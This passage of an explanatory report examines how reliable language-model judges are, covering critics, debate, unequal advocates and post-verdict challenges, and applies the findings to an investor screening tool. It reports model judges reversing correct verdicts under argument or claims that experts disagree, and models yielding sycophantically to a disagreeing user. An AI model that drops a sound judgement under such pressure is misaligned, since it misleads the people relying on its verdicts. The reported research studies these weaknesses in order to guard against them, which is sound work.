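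Adding the critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings of models. With the main prompts, the judge's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect answers, rose by 14 to 16 points in these pairings. The share of wrong answers the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before, so they had not just become stricter.

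The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairings. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in either of those two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

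DealsFlow doesn't clearly meet either condition. Its sceptic is the same model as the first reader, and the code accepts a lower score without anyone checking the objection behind it. Objections to a pitch are also harder to check than objections to a program. A judge can run a program on the input that supposedly breaks it, but has no such test for the claim that a market is smaller than the founders think.

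Debate seems to help people more reliably than it helps models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct, and the two groups ended only nine points apart.

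Debate had mixed effects on model judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. These models already answered most questions correctly, so there were fewer errors for debate to correct and more correct answers for it to overturn. Groups of up to seven model judges were not significantly more accurate after deliberating or voting, whereas voting weighted by confidence raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%.

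Other recent experiments are more favourable to debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat consultancy for all five types of judge tested, including people and ordinary language models. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) found the same on questions about images, but both methods could make the final answers worse when one advocate was much less accurate than the other.

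*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. An investor who asks a model to argue against a firm that the model rates highly may therefore get a weak case, which the judge could mistake for evidence that the firm is strong.

### When one side has the better advocate

The legal study by Suttle and Lillis also measured how much an advocate's skill matters when a judge reads arguments from both sides. It used the same 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of different ability served as advocates and wrote arguments for each side. In each trial, a judge model read the facts and one argument per side, written by different advocates. Because sides were assigned at random, each advocate should have won about half of its cases if only the merits mattered.

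Suttle and Lillis ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judges, some of which were the same model with different settings. For each pair of advocates, they calculated

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases that each advocate won and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, persuadability is 0.25, which is how far the win rate is from 50%. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%.

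The table shows the win rates for six of the judges. The last column shows how often the verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides in a follow-up test.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, average pair | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair | Verdict changes with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last column) | 61% | 67% | 11% |
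| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69% | 87% | 24% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% | 82% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% |

The averages slightly exaggerate the advocates' influence because the formula counts whichever advocate won more cases as the stronger one. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would seem to favour the stronger advocate in 54% of trials. But the preferences of all 20 judges were too large for chance to explain.

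A judge can also seem hard to persuade because it can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. The stronger advocate had one of its lowest win rates when GPT-5 nano was the judge, but GPT-5 nano changed more than half of its verdicts when the order changed. Suttle and Lillis suspect that it was partly choosing at random.

Hearing both sides is much better than hearing one. In the test of one-sided arguments described earlier, Qwen3 32B switched sides 93% of the time after reading an argument against its first decision. With an argument from each side, the stronger advocate won 70% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but a 70% win rate leaves far more room for the merits to affect the outcome. Hearing two sides also largely stopped the Claude models from giving way to a user who disagreed, since there was no longer a single user's opinion to agree with.

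The remaining bias favours the more skilled advocate, and some of it may be justified if that advocate makes better points. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate model a summary of the arguments from the real case and had it argue against a copy of itself without the summary. The informed copy won a majority of cases in all eight comparisons (51% to 68%), so content mattered at least a little.

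Presentation probably mattered too. Two law graduates compared the arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the model judges did. The model judges ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are a rough standard. Nobody has run the same experiment on real judges. Suttle (2026) says in *Judge Dread?* that we therefore don't know whether models are more or less persuadable than real judges.

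An investor who commissions a case against a firm could create the same imbalance. The judge would lean towards the founders if they used a better model or a professional writer, and against a firm that deserved the money if the investor's model were the better advocate. Having the same model write both cases from the same facts would reduce the difference in skill, and running every comparison in both orders would show which verdicts depend on the order.

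### Challenging a verdict

An advocate can also argue with the judge after it has decided. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 100 prompts. The judges changed 2 of their 200 verdicts when the researchers repeated the question, and none when the researchers neutrally asked them to reconsider. But when the researchers argued for the answer that the judge had rejected, 49% of the verdicts reversed. The most effective challenge was to say that outside experts disagreed, which reversed 74%.

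Going by people's preferences between the answers, 64% of the reversals replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. The challenge reversed a larger share of the wrong verdicts (54%) than of the right ones (45%), but about two-thirds of the original verdicts had been right.

A second test suggests that the judges treated any challenge as a sign that they were wrong, rather than simply following the challenger. Dutta and Moharir chose which answer the challenger would argue for without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the verdict. The judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, with no net movement towards the challenger's answer. These figures imply reversal rates of about 18% when the challenger disagreed with the verdict and about 21% when it agreed. It is unclear why disagreement reversed so many more verdicts in the first test.

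Both judges are older models, and the newer GPT-6 Luna usually stuck to its correct answers in Basta and colleagues' experiment. Even so, an investor shouldn't let founders argue directly with the model that rejected them. If a founder has a genuine correction, such as a missing audit, the investor can add it to the file and give the whole file to a copy of the judge that has not seen the first verdict.
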